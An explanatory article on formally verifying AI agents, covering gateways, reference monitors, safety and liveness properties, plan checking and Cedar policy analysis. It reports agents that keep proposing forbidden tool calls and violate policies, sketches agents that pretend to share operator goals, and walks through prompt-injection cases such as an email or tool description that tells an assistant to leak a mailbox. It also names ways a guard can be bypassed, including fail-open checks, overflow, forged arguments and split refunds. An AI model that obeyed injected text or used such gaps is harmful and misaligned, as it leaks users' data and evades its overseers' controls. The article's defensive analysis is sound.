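# Formal verification of AI agent behaviour: what can be proved from a written policy and a model of the system boundary

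## What a proof about an AI agent covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software, or an exact description of it, has a stated property. Engineers developed it for ordinary programs, in which a person wrote every step. Researchers and companies now apply it to AI agents, in which a language model decides what to do next. What a proof shows about an agent depends heavily on which part of the system it covers.

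A language model only produces text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes how an agent wraps the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the loop repeats until the task ends. The proposed action is usually a tool call, which has no effect on the world until software executes it. A tool call consists of the name of a function and its arguments, such as "issue a refund, order 1182, 40 dollars".

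The people who deploy an agent normally give it a written policy, which is a set of rules in ordinary language. A formal policy states the same rules in a language with exact meaning, so that a program can evaluate or analyse them. The system boundary is the interface where the agent's outputs become effects, for example a gateway that receives every tool call before the payment service does. The usual proof methods apply to the formal policy and the gateway but not to the language model, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody has an exact description of what it will do.

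Proofs are useful because testing can't show that a system has no flaws. Anderson (1972) made this point in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, when discussing "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown. A proof covers every case in the description it starts from, but no others.

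### A refund agent and three claims

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. The written policy has two sentences: refund customers whose goods arrived damaged or never arrived, and send any refund of 500 dollars or more to a manager. The agent can look up orders, write to customers and call a refund tool. Each refund call goes to a gateway, whose formal policy is a single rule that permits a refund if the amount is under 500 dollars and refuses it otherwise. Someone at the shop might then announce that the agent is "formally verified", and could mean any of these:

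1. The policy claim: the formal policy has some property, for instance that it permits no refund of 500 dollars or more.
2. The boundary claim: the gateway software allows only what the formal policy permits.
3. The behaviour claim: the agent, left to itself, would act as the policy says.

A proof about the policy covers only the written rules. It is trivial for one rule but difficult for hundreds of overlapping rules and exceptions. Even after the proof succeeds, the gateway can let a 900-dollar refund through if a programmer put the check on the normal path but forgot the retry path, or if the code crashes and allows the call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) put four small checks in front of an airline-booking agent's tools and made them "fail open", meaning that the call goes ahead if a check throws an error. This was meant to keep bugs in the checks from blocking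 legitimate work, but it also means that a flawless rule stops nothing when its code fails. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a research guard for tool-using agents, does the opposite and refuses the call when evidence is missing or malformed.

Suppose the gateway is also correct. The agent could still request a 900-dollar refund in every conversation. The gateway would refuse each time, and the boundary claim would stay true. Something close to this happened when Sankar and colleagues ran five small and mid-sized Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. With the guard, they executed none but kept proposing them. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed. Sankar and colleagues write that the guarantee concerns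 "the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning".

Giving a model the written policy is not evidence for the behaviour claim either. In the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, the policy exists only as prose in the agent's instructions, and the tools accept any well-formed call. With gpt-4o-mini, an older budget model from OpenAI, 78 percent of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. The stronger gpt-5.2 still triggered the paper's checks in 43 of 250 runs, though some of these may have been false positives, since one of the four checks had a precision of only 5 percent in the paper's audit. Newer models may well do better, but how much better has to be measured, because it can't be derived from a proof about the gateway.

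That independence also means that the main theorem of David and colleagues holds for every possible agent, including one that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page and one that only pretends to share its operator's goals. A shop that has established the boundary claim does not need to trust the model for anything the claim covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security firms, recommends building agents on this basis, treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program.

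### When a proof about a model carries over

Any proof about the gateway and the agent together needs an action model, which describes the actions the agent can take and what each one does. The proof is about this model, and whether it also holds for the shop depends on an exact condition relating the model to the real system.

A trace is one possible sequence of the agent's actions and their results. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of traces, namely those that are acceptable, and a program has the property if all its traces lie in the set. Write R for the traces that the real system can produce, M for the traces that the action model allows, and P for the acceptable ones. The proof establishes M ⊆ P. The shop wants R ⊆ P. What connects the two is

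R ⊆ M: every real trace is also a trace of the model.

The proof shows that the policy permits every trace in the model (M ⊆ P). If the model includes every trace the real system can produce (R ⊆ M), the policy permits all of those too. The proof doesn't cover any real trace that the model leaves out.

A model that satisfies the condition is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and usually much more. The simplest one for the refund agent lets the modelled agent call any of its tools, with any arguments, in any order, any number of times. No language model with the same tools can do anything the modelled agent can't. So if no refund of 500 dollars or more gets past the gateway in this model, none will get past it in the shop, whichever language model the shop uses.

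The drawback of the permissive model is false alarms. Suppose the shop also wants to prove that no order gets two refunds. In the permissive model the agent can ask twice, for 450 dollars each time, and the proof fails. If the real payment service would reject the second request, the violation exists only in the model, and an engineer can remove it by adding the payment service's behaviour to the description. Somebody then has to check that this added assumption is true.

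An under-approximation leaves out some things that the real system can do. Suppose the action model includes the refund tool but omits the order-editing tool's ability to grant store credit. A correct proof could then show that no single call in the model gives a customer 500 dollars or more, while the real agent could grant 800 dollars in credit with one edit to an order. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the same problem with a rule that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The rule captures the requirement only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Under-approximations are still useful for finding faults, since a violation that the real system can reproduce is a real violation, but they cannot show that there are no faults.

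An action model built from logs of an agent running without a gateway can also be an under-approximation, because refusals change what the agent tries next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reran 389 attack tasks with and without a gate in which a small language model judged each call. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. With a different judge model, the numbers were 29 and 22. Logs from the ungated runs would not contain the successful attacks that occurred only with the gate.

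A requirement that compares traces with one another does not transfer to the real agent, even from an over-approximation. An example is "the size of a refund reveals nothing about the customer's nationality", which no single trace can satisfy or violate. The requirement holds in the permissive model, where any customer can get any refund. A real agent that gives one nationality larger refunds violates it, although the agent's traces are a subset of the model's. Schneider uses the same reasoning to show that restrictions on information flow are not properties in the sense defined above.

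### Safety and liveness

The properties that fit the definition come in two basic kinds. A safety property requires that something never happens, for example that no refund of 500 dollars or more executes. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that every customer with a valid claim gets the money. Alpern and Schneider defined the difference precisely by what a finite part of a trace can establish.

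P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning whose continuations are all outside P too. For example, once the 900-dollar refund has gone out, nothing that follows makes the trace acceptable. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has a continuation in P. For example, however long the customer has waited, the payment could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite log shows a violation. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "A manager eventually approves, and no refund goes out before that" combines the safety property that no refund goes out before approval with the liveness property that a manager eventually approves.

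Liveness properties, such as the customer eventually being paid, are hard to prove in a permissive model. If the model allows the agent to do anything, it includes traces in which the agent does nothing and the customer is never paid. Proofs that treat the language model as unpredictable therefore mostly concern safety. Safety alone is easy to satisfy, since a gateway that refuses every call meets the 500-dollar limit.

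A proof that the refund agent never overpays would also hold for an agent that never pays refunds at all. Real guards can move some way towards this. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues ran their guard in a setting that granted no permission to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which a verifier blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. That result comes from a single study, and the survey rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

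### Reference monitors and what they can enforce

The gateway in the refund example applies a much older idea, the reference monitor. In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson had to assume that one of them might be hostile and able to write arbitrary programs. The proposed answer was a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse completely. The more detailed *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates "small enough" with being capable of proof.

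Anderson's report measured a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635, against these requirements. The system checked memory accesses by user programs but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse in full. For certification, the report required a proof that the model is secure and a separate demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. It also listed what the concept doesn't cover, such as identifying the user, providing physical security and ensuring that the hardware works.

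*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the scheme to agents, with the language model in place of the hostile user's program. The requirement that the monitor run on every access is now usually called complete mediation. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. For the refund agent, this would include the operating system under the gateway, the formal policy itself (if the shop has not analysed it) and the payment service, which must carry out each call as written.

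How much can such a monitor achieve, even a perfect one? Schneider answered this for all mechanisms that watch the steps of a running system and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They can enforce only safety properties. The argument is short:

- The monitor judges one run at a time, so what it enforces must be a condition on single traces. This already excludes the nationality example.
- It has only the steps so far to go on. If the run so far is unacceptable, it has to stop there, even if some later step would have put things right, because that step might never come.
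- If it rejects a run at all, it does so after finitely many steps.

A condition with these three features is a safety property. Schneider's example is a seller who takes a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, since the seller can stop. Similarly, the shop's gateway can block a wrong refund but cannot make the agent issue the correct one. Most agent gateways refuse a single call and let the run continue, whereas Schneider's monitors end the run. Schneider notes that also allowing monitors to refuse with a notice would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

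A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "Every valid claim is paid within five days" is a safety property, because if a claim is still unpaid on the sixth day, the violation is permanent and visible in the log. But a monitor cannot prevent that violation, because it cannot stop time. Ray shows that when an agent's tool calls are irreversible, a gate with perfect information about each call can enforce exactly those safety policies for which it has enough memory to recognise an acceptable history. It can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping one running total per recipient and day. It cannot enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot reverse a payment after releasing it, and blocking payments in advance would also stop those that would have been confirmed.

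A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay an effect as well as release or refuse it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor around language-model agents, holds an effect in a staging area while the agent carries on, then releases or discards it later. Such a monitor could satisfy the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. This helps only if the effect can wait and the agent can sensibly continue on the basis of an effect that may never happen. By contrast, the monitor in *Soteria* (2026), a planning and enforcement system for agents, checks its safety rules before each tool call but its liveness rules only after the task ends, when it can report a liveness violation but no longer prevent it.

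### Where a guarantee can break

Four links connect what the shop's owner wants to what happens to the shop's money: intent to text, text to formal rules, rules to code, and code to real effects.

The owner wanted a human to review every large claim, but the written policy covers only "any refund of 500 dollars or more". An agent can therefore settle a 900-dollar order with two refunds of 450 without violating it. A solver won't detect this because the owner's intention isn't written down. Applying the threshold to the total refunded per order would close the gap, and a gateway could enforce it, but someone has to notice the gap first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the question of whether a policy captures what people meant among the open research problems.

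Half of the shop's policy was lost when it was translated into formal rules. No argument of a refund call corresponds to "damaged", so the formal rule checks only the amount and allows a refund of 499 dollars for goods in perfect condition. Even a text that looks technical leaves decisions open. David and colleagues examine a brief for a security test that allows work on "all subdomains" of a client's site, and ask whether this includes a subdomain that points to another company's servers. Whoever writes the formal rule has to pick an answer, and the proof will succeed either way. If a language model does the translation, it can also introduce errors. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the parts of the benchmark's policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model that compared the runs with the full prose policy flagged 9.7 percent of the unguarded episodes and 5.6 percent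 of the guarded ones. These figures are rough because the judge was one of the models under test, but the direction is what one would expect.

Proof is most useful for showing that code enforces the rules. Sankar and colleagues write policies as programs in Lean 4, a language for writing both software and machine-checked proofs about it. They independently defined what a policy means, then proved that the checker permits a call only if the history of the run satisfies that definition. The predicates in the proof are the same code that runs. David and colleagues, who also use Lean, note that it confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but that whether the definitions describe the deployed system is a separate assumption.

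The last link depends on complete mediation and on the gateway having correct information. Suppose the gateway checks a refund of 499 against a limit of 500 and allows it, but the payment service reads the amount in the currency of the order. If the customer paid in Kuwaiti dinars, the shop has refunded more than 1,500 dollars. A refund can also go out twice if the payment service is slow to answer and the agent tries again. Sankar and colleagues guard against this by recording each call before the tool runs, so that the agent cannot repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown. Their system rejects calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands. David and colleagues point out that a monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect which server an agent connects to, but encryption hides whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a form.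 A rule that permits only reading therefore needs a monitor that handles the request before encryption.

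## Agents whose decisions are written as a program

The behaviour claim, that an agent left to itself would act as its policy says, can be proved only when an ordinary program, rather than a language model, picks the actions. A program has an exact description that a tool can analyse. Researchers used this approach to verify robots and satellites about ten years before language models began to call tools. In a more recent proposal, a language model writes the program, so part of the method still applies.

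### Beliefs, goals and plans

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) studies machines that combine two kinds of software. A control system handles continuous quantities such as speed and fuel pressure, and a separate "rational agent" makes the decisions that a pilot or operator would otherwise make.

The agent is a program written in Gwendolen, a language built around beliefs, goals and plans, all of which are technical terms here. A belief is an entry in the program's database, such as "thruster x is broken", and a goal is an entry for something the program keeps trying to bring about. A plan is a rule with a trigger, a guard and a body. When the trigger occurs and the guard is true of the current beliefs and goals, the program carries out the steps in the body.

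One example is a cruise control for cars. The agent starts with the goal of driving at the speed limit. That goal triggers a plan whose guard is "can accelerate" and whose body is "accelerate, then wait". Another rule makes "can accelerate" true when the database contains the entry "safe" and the driver is using neither pedal. If "safe" disappears, another plan applies the brakes. The entry comes from software outside the agent, which uses positions and speeds to work out whether the gap to the car in front is large enough.

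The property they proved is

□(A accelerate → B safe)

where □ means "at every moment", A means "the agent's last action was", and B means "the agent's beliefs imply". In words, whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that the gap is safe. Dennis and colleagues describe their general aim as showing that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The cruise control property is a little stronger than that, since an agent with no belief about the gap at all could accelerate without breaking the general rule.

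### Checking every combination of inputs

A model checker explores all possible executions of a system and reports any that violate a given property. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker built on a tool that runs Java programs on a special virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point in an execution and try a different continuation. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF could run the agent's actual code rather than a separate model of the agent, which might have been wrong.

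The agent's surroundings did need a model, so Dennis and colleagues went through the software that feeds the agent and listed every belief it could supply. During checking, the modelled environment supplied these beliefs in arbitrary combinations. The single-lane cruise control has four such inputs, each present or absent, which makes 16 combinations at every step, including one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. The model therefore over-approximates real traffic, although Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could produce even that combination.

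In the satellite example, each satellite had to take up a position in a formation and switch to a second fuel line if the first one ruptured. Before model checking, the team tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on a physical test rig. The exhaustive search still found situations that the agent's plans didn't handle. In one, the agent had already aborted a manoeuvre when a report arrived that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. The team added plans for both.

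The times below are for a dual-core laptop of the period.

| Agent and situation | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | It eventually believes it is holding its position, if planning and movement succeed | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, thruster x can break | The same, if repairs also succeed | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any thruster can break | It eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
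| Leader of four satellites, one formation | It never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader of four satellites, two formations | Whenever it believes they form a square, it later believes they form a line, if all respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These programs are tiny by commercial standards, and the paper describes the method's slowness as the most urgent problem. The slowness also limited what the model could include. For the property in the second row, building the model took too long once thrusters y and z could also break, so that result covers only faults in x. The paper also assumes that inputs change only when the agent acts, which excludes a thruster failing while the program is still choosing a plan. The environment is an under-approximation in these respects, but the paper lists the permitted inputs beside each result, so readers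 can see what is missing.

### Whether the beliefs are true

A proof about beliefs leaves open whether the beliefs are correct. Dennis and colleagues show how to bridge this with a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. The model checker established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To get from there to "the robot finds the person", they needed three assumptions:

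- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot is always in the square where it believes it is.
- The person doesn't move.

With these assumptions added, an automatic logic prover derived the conclusion. Without the third, the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already left. Dennis and colleagues prefer this approach to a detailed simulation of the world because the assumptions appear in the theorem, where a user can read them. Each assumption still needs evidence from outside the proof, such as a sensor test.

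In the cruise control, everything rests on the entry "safe". Loos, Platzer and Nistor had earlier proved that cars which follow a certain distance rule don't collide, and Dennis and colleagues took the rule from them. It can be derived with school physics. Suppose the car behind is at position x_f with speed v_f. In the worst case it accelerates at rate A for a reaction time ε, then brakes at rate b, while the car in front, at x_l with speed v_l, brakes at the maximum rate B. The car behind stops short of the one in front if

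x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B.

The formula printed by Dennis and colleagues omits the term εv_f, the distance the car travels at its existing speed during the reaction time. At 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and a reaction time of one second, the omission shortens the required gap by 42 metres. It may be only a misprint, but the model checker would have returned the same result with either formula, because it takes "safe" as an input and does not check how other software calculates it.

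If the refund agent from the previous section also used a program to make its decisions, a model checker could prove that it never pays unless it believes the goods arrived damaged or not at all. The proof would not show that this belief is true, so a customer could still get a refund by lying about the damage.

### Why the method does not reach language models

A formula such as "B safe" must refer to something inside the agent. In Gwendolen, it refers to a database entry that is either present or absent. A language model computes its next token from billions of numerical weights, and it has no table where a checker could look up whether it believes "this recipient is an outsider".

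The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle. The cruise control has 16 possible input combinations at each step. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible thousand-token emails it could receive. Verification with the 2013 checker was already difficult with three thrusters.

Some newer tools analyse neural networks mathematically, without trying inputs one by one. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, 2025) describes the progress of such tools on "first-order, linear specifications" about small-to-medium-sized networks. Such a specification might require an output to stay below some number whenever every input is within a given range. Large language models are far bigger, and nobody knows how to write "this message gives away nothing confidential" as a set of linear inequalities.

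A language model usually picks each token at random according to computed probabilities. Unless the surrounding software excludes some tokens, every token has a probability above zero, so any tool call has some chance of appearing, however small. The claim "the model never proposes a forbidden call" is therefore false if taken literally, and cannot be proved.

### A plan that is checked before it runs

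Erik Meijer, a computer scientist known for his work on programming languages at Microsoft and Meta, proposes in *Guardians of the Agents* (ACM Queue, 2025) to verify a language model's written plan rather than the model itself. The model writes the complete plan as a small program instead of calling tools one at a time. An interpreter runs the program only after a checker has established that it satisfies a formal policy.

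His main example is an email assistant with the tools `fetch_mail` and `send_email`. A user named Michelle asks it to fetch and summarise her emails. One message in her inbox comes from an attacker and contains instructions for the assistant to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address without mentioning it. An ordinary agent mistakes these instructions for part of its task and sends the summary. Michelle gets a list of her other emails and has no sign that anything is wrong.

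With a plan, the same request goes like this:

1. The model sees Michelle's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes three steps: call `fetch_mail` and store the result under the name `emails_fetched`, pass that to a summarising tool and store the result as `email_summary`, and return `email_summary` to Michelle.
2. The checker compares the plan with the policy. One rule forbids any flow of data from fetched emails into the body of a `send_email` call whose recipient is outside the company. This plan sends nothing, so it passes.
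3. The interpreter fetches the emails. The attacker's message is now part of the value stored as `emails_fetched`, and the interpreter has no step that treats stored text as instructions.
4. The summarising tool is itself a language model, and it does read the attacker's text. The text may distort the summary, but the tool can only return a string. The plan contains no call that would send the string anywhere except to Michelle.

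So far, the protection has come from completing the plan before the attacker's text arrives. The checker matters when the bad instruction reaches the model before it writes the plan. Meijer gives the example of a tool description that contains an instruction to send a copy of all summaries to an outside address "for compliance reasons". The model may then add a fourth step to the plan, `send_email`, with `email_summary` as the body. The checker traces the data from the fetch to the summary to the outgoing message, finds that the recipient is an outsider, and rejects the plan before the interpreter fetches any email. A run-time monitor could also block the last call, but by then the agent would have retrieved and processed the private emails.

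The check is reliable only if it describes the tools correctly. It has to treat a summary as containing data from the emails, even though the summariser is a separate program with unpredictable output. The safe choice is to assume that every tool's output depends on all of its inputs. This over-approximates the flow of data and will sometimes block harmless plans, such as one that tells a colleague at another firm how many emails arrived today. The check also has to identify tools correctly. Meijer's article uses both `fetch_mail` and `fetch_email` for the same tool. A checker that compared names literally and recognised only one of them would find no private data in a plan that used the other, and would approve the leak.

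A second example concerns whether a plan does what the user asked. The user wants to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a plan that deletes every text file (`*.txt`). If the only requirement is that foo.txt and bar.txt no longer exist afterwards, the plan meets it. To address this, Meijer adds a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same, to the description of the delete tool. It states that files that don't match the pattern remain untouched. The faulty plan still meets the original requirement, so the plan must also be required to leave all files other than foo.txt and bar.txt in place. A correct plan, which deletes the two files one by one, can then pass because the tool's frame condition guarantees that each deletion leaves other files untouched.

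A company can write the email rule, "no private emails to outsiders", once and apply it to every plan. The file requirement, "only these two files", belongs to a single request, so someone would have to formalise each request as it comes in. Some requirements have no formal version at all. Meijer said in a 2026 talk that an answer's being safe is "not a mathematical property".

### What the proof covers in a single run

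While an approved plan is running, it determines every action, and the checker has already examined it. In the notation of the previous section, M is the set of traces that the plan allows and R is the set that the interpreter can produce. R ⊆ M holds if the interpreter follows the plan and the tools behave as described. For that run, one can prove the behaviour claim for whatever the formal policy covers.

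AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of the same talk, includes a small version in the proof language Lean. Its plans can read a file, delete a file or finish with an answer, and the policy forbids deletion. The steps after a read may depend on the file's contents, so the proof has to cover all possible contents. An approved plan therefore contains no deletion on any path. The proof does not rule out a faulty interpreter that deletes files while carrying out a read, so the interpreter is part of the trusted base.

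In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. A language model can write both without being trusted, because the checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) traces its approach to this technique and applies it to business rules, using an SMT solver (a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula) to check each plan against them.

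The proof about Michelle's first plan does not make the model more trustworthy, and it does not cover the new plan that her next request produces. Like the refund agent at its gateway, the model can keep proposing plans that the checker has to reject.

The guarantee also depends on the agent running exactly what the checker approved. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates a plan written in ordinary language into a formal one, which a model checker then analyses. A positive result applies only to the translation, so an agent that follows the original plan may behave differently.

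### Tasks that need new decisions

A plan can branch on results that its author foresaw, such as a language model's answer to whether an email is urgent. An attacker's email might then influence which branch runs, but the checker has approved every branch. Writing such a plan is difficult when nobody can list the possible next steps in advance. An agent investigating why a server is slow, for example, runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command based on what it found. Dantas and colleagues note that static analysis, which examines a plan without running it, can't verify plans that an agent generates in response to what it encounters, and that most realistic agents work this way. Meijer concedes that nobody has formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's usefulness, though he expects it to improve the model's reasoning.

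One compromise is to have the model write a new plan after each important result. This gives up some of the protection in the email example, because the model has read the emails, including the attacker's, before it writes the second plan. It also allows information to leak even if each plan is proved safe separately. For example, the first plan might fetch the emails and return a summary, and the second might send an outsider a message whose text the model copied from that summary. A checker that examines only the second plan treats the text as a constant, with no link to the emails. Catching the leak requires a record, carried from plan to plan, of what the model has already seen.

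*Soteria* re-plans in this way at each turn of a conversation. Before any tool runs, a program verifier called Dafny checks that each call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. In one airline example, the plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels the reservation. The policy also requires a check that no flight on the reservation has already taken place. Dafny rejects the plan because it omits this check.

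Unlike Meijer's interpreter, the language model that carries out a plan in *Soteria* can normally depart from it. In tests on 50 airline tasks, with unverified plans and no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 policy violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 27. Verifying the plans reduced these only to 10 and 24. Violations fell to zero when a monitor checked each call against the policy and the calls already made. A working monitor should produce this result, because the evaluation counts violations of the rules that the monitor enforces.

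The plans helped the agents finish their work. With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52 percent with only the written policy. The average cost per task rose from 32 to 80 cents, which the paper attributes to replanning at every turn. On long file and document tasks that needed only one plan each, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents. The full system completed 19 percent of these tasks. Without it, the model completed 30 percent, but only 12 percent without a violation.

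## Checking permission policies with a solver in Cedar and NVIDIA OpenShell

An agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one has no complete plan to verify in advance. Its permissions are easier to analyse because they are a fairly short text with an exact meaning, so a solver can check them before the agent starts work.

Cedar is a language for writing such permissions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, developed it for ordinary applications, for example to decide who may edit a shared list. AWS now also uses it in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. NVIDIA is adopting it for OpenShell, open-source software that confines agents to a sandbox.

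### How a tool call becomes a decision

In AgentCore, a gateway stands between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* follows one refund call through it. The agent sends the name of a tool, `RefundTool__process_refund`, and two arguments, order 12345 and an amount of 450. A token from the login system identifies the user. From these the gateway builds an authorization request with four parts:

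- The principal is whoever makes the request, here user-123, taken from the token.
- The action is the tool to be called.
- The resource is the gateway itself.
- The context holds the arguments, here the order number and the amount.

Other facts in the token, such as the user's role, become tags on the principal. Cedar then compares the request with the policies. With shortened names, the refund shop's rule looks like this:

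```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };
```

Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, and denies everything else. For instance, it denies a 900-dollar refund because no permit covers it, even though no policy forbids it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* adds a forbid for orders more than 90 days old. That forbid overrides every permit, including any added later.

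The order of the policies doesn't affect Cedar's decision. Policies can't store or change anything during evaluation, and the language has no general loops, so evaluation always ends. Policy writers give up some expressive power. For example, they can use simple wildcard patterns but not regular expressions. In return, each policy is equivalent to one finite condition on one request, which is the form a solver needs.

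Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). This is safe for a permit policy, but ignoring a forbid policy can allow an action it was meant to block. Cedar's validator checks policies in advance against a schema, which lists the possible actions and the types of their arguments. It catches misspelt attribute names and comparisons between a number and text, but it can't rule out arithmetic overflow. Suppose the shop permits all refunds except those for which `amount * 100 > 50000`, a forbid policy whose limit someone wrote in cents. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so the multiplication overflows for a refund of 100 quadrillion dollars. Cedar then skips the forbid policy and permits the refund.

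Whether a policy can be bypassed also depends on where its values come from. AWS points out that the model writes the tool's arguments itself but can't invent the facts in the login token. If a policy checks for the manager role in a `role` argument instead of the token, the agent can pass the check by writing "manager" in the tool call. A solver treats both values as unknowns and gives the same answers about both policies.

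AgentCore also uses the policies to shorten the list of tools that the agent sees. It evaluates the policies without specifying a tool's arguments and hides the tool if every possible call would be refused. The gateway would refuse those calls anyway, so the main gain is probably fewer wasted attempts, although AWS presents the filtering as removing a class of risk.

None of this protects a tool that the agent can reach without going through the gateway. The gateway also has a LOG_ONLY mode, meant for testing, in which it records Cedar's decisions but lets every call through. A proof that the policy permits no refund of 500 dollars or more is still valid in that mode, but the gateway doesn't block those refunds.

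### One policy change, worked through

Suppose the shop decides that managers may refund any amount, and someone adds a second policy:

```
permit (principal in Role::"manager", action == Action::"refund", resource);
```

Does the new pair of policies allow anything that the old policy did not? Testers could try a few hundred requests, but a solver can treat the request itself as the unknown. Write a for the amount and m for "the principal is a manager". For refund calls, the two versions become

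old: a < 500

new: a < 500 ∨ m

where ∨ means "or". A request that only the new version allows makes the second formula true and the first one false. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the question is whether any values satisfy

(a < 500 ∨ m) ∧ ¬(a < 500).

SMT solvers share an input language, in which the query looks like this:

```
(declare-const a Int)
(declare-const m Bool)
(assert (or (< a 500) m))
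(assert (not (< a 500)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

A typical solver first treats "a < 500" as a statement that is either true or false, without looking at the number. The second `assert` makes it false. The first `assert` requires at least one of its two parts to be true, so m must be true. The arithmetic part of the solver then looks for a number that isn't below 500. The solver reports `sat`, for "satisfiable", with values such as a = 600 and m = true. In this counterexample, a manager refunds 600 dollars, which the old policy would have denied. The amount could be any number from 500 upwards, depending on the solver.

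Swapping the two versions shows whether the change took any permission away:

(a < 500) ∧ ¬(a < 500 ∨ m).

This requires a to be below 500 and also not below 500, so the solver reports `unsat`. No request exists that the old version allowed and the new one refuses, whatever the amount and whoever the user. The two answers together determine how the versions compare. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source toolkit for such checks, uses four labels:

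| Does the new version allow something extra? | Does it refuse something the old one allowed? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

The shop's change is "more permissive", as its owner intended. The solver can't determine whether an extra permission is a mistake, so a person still has to read the result. The check is most useful when a change looks harmless. In one of AWS's examples, a policy gives a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more unless they include limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception and so widens the permit, although the added condition reads like a further restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it didn't get before.

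A policy change can just as easily remove access by mistake. AWS splits one policy for a photo-sharing service into three to make it easier to read. The first permits owners to see their photos, the second permits everyone to see image files, and the third forbids access to private files. The comparison returns "less permissive" because the third policy also blocks owners from their own private photos.

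A solver can also check a single version of a policy. If a permit requires the customer to be in both the gold tier and the platinum tier, no request can satisfy it, and the author probably meant "or". A permit for refunds under 100 dollars has no effect if a forbid covers refunds up to 500 dollars for the same customers. AgentCore runs these kinds of checks when someone attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects the attachment if it finds such an error.

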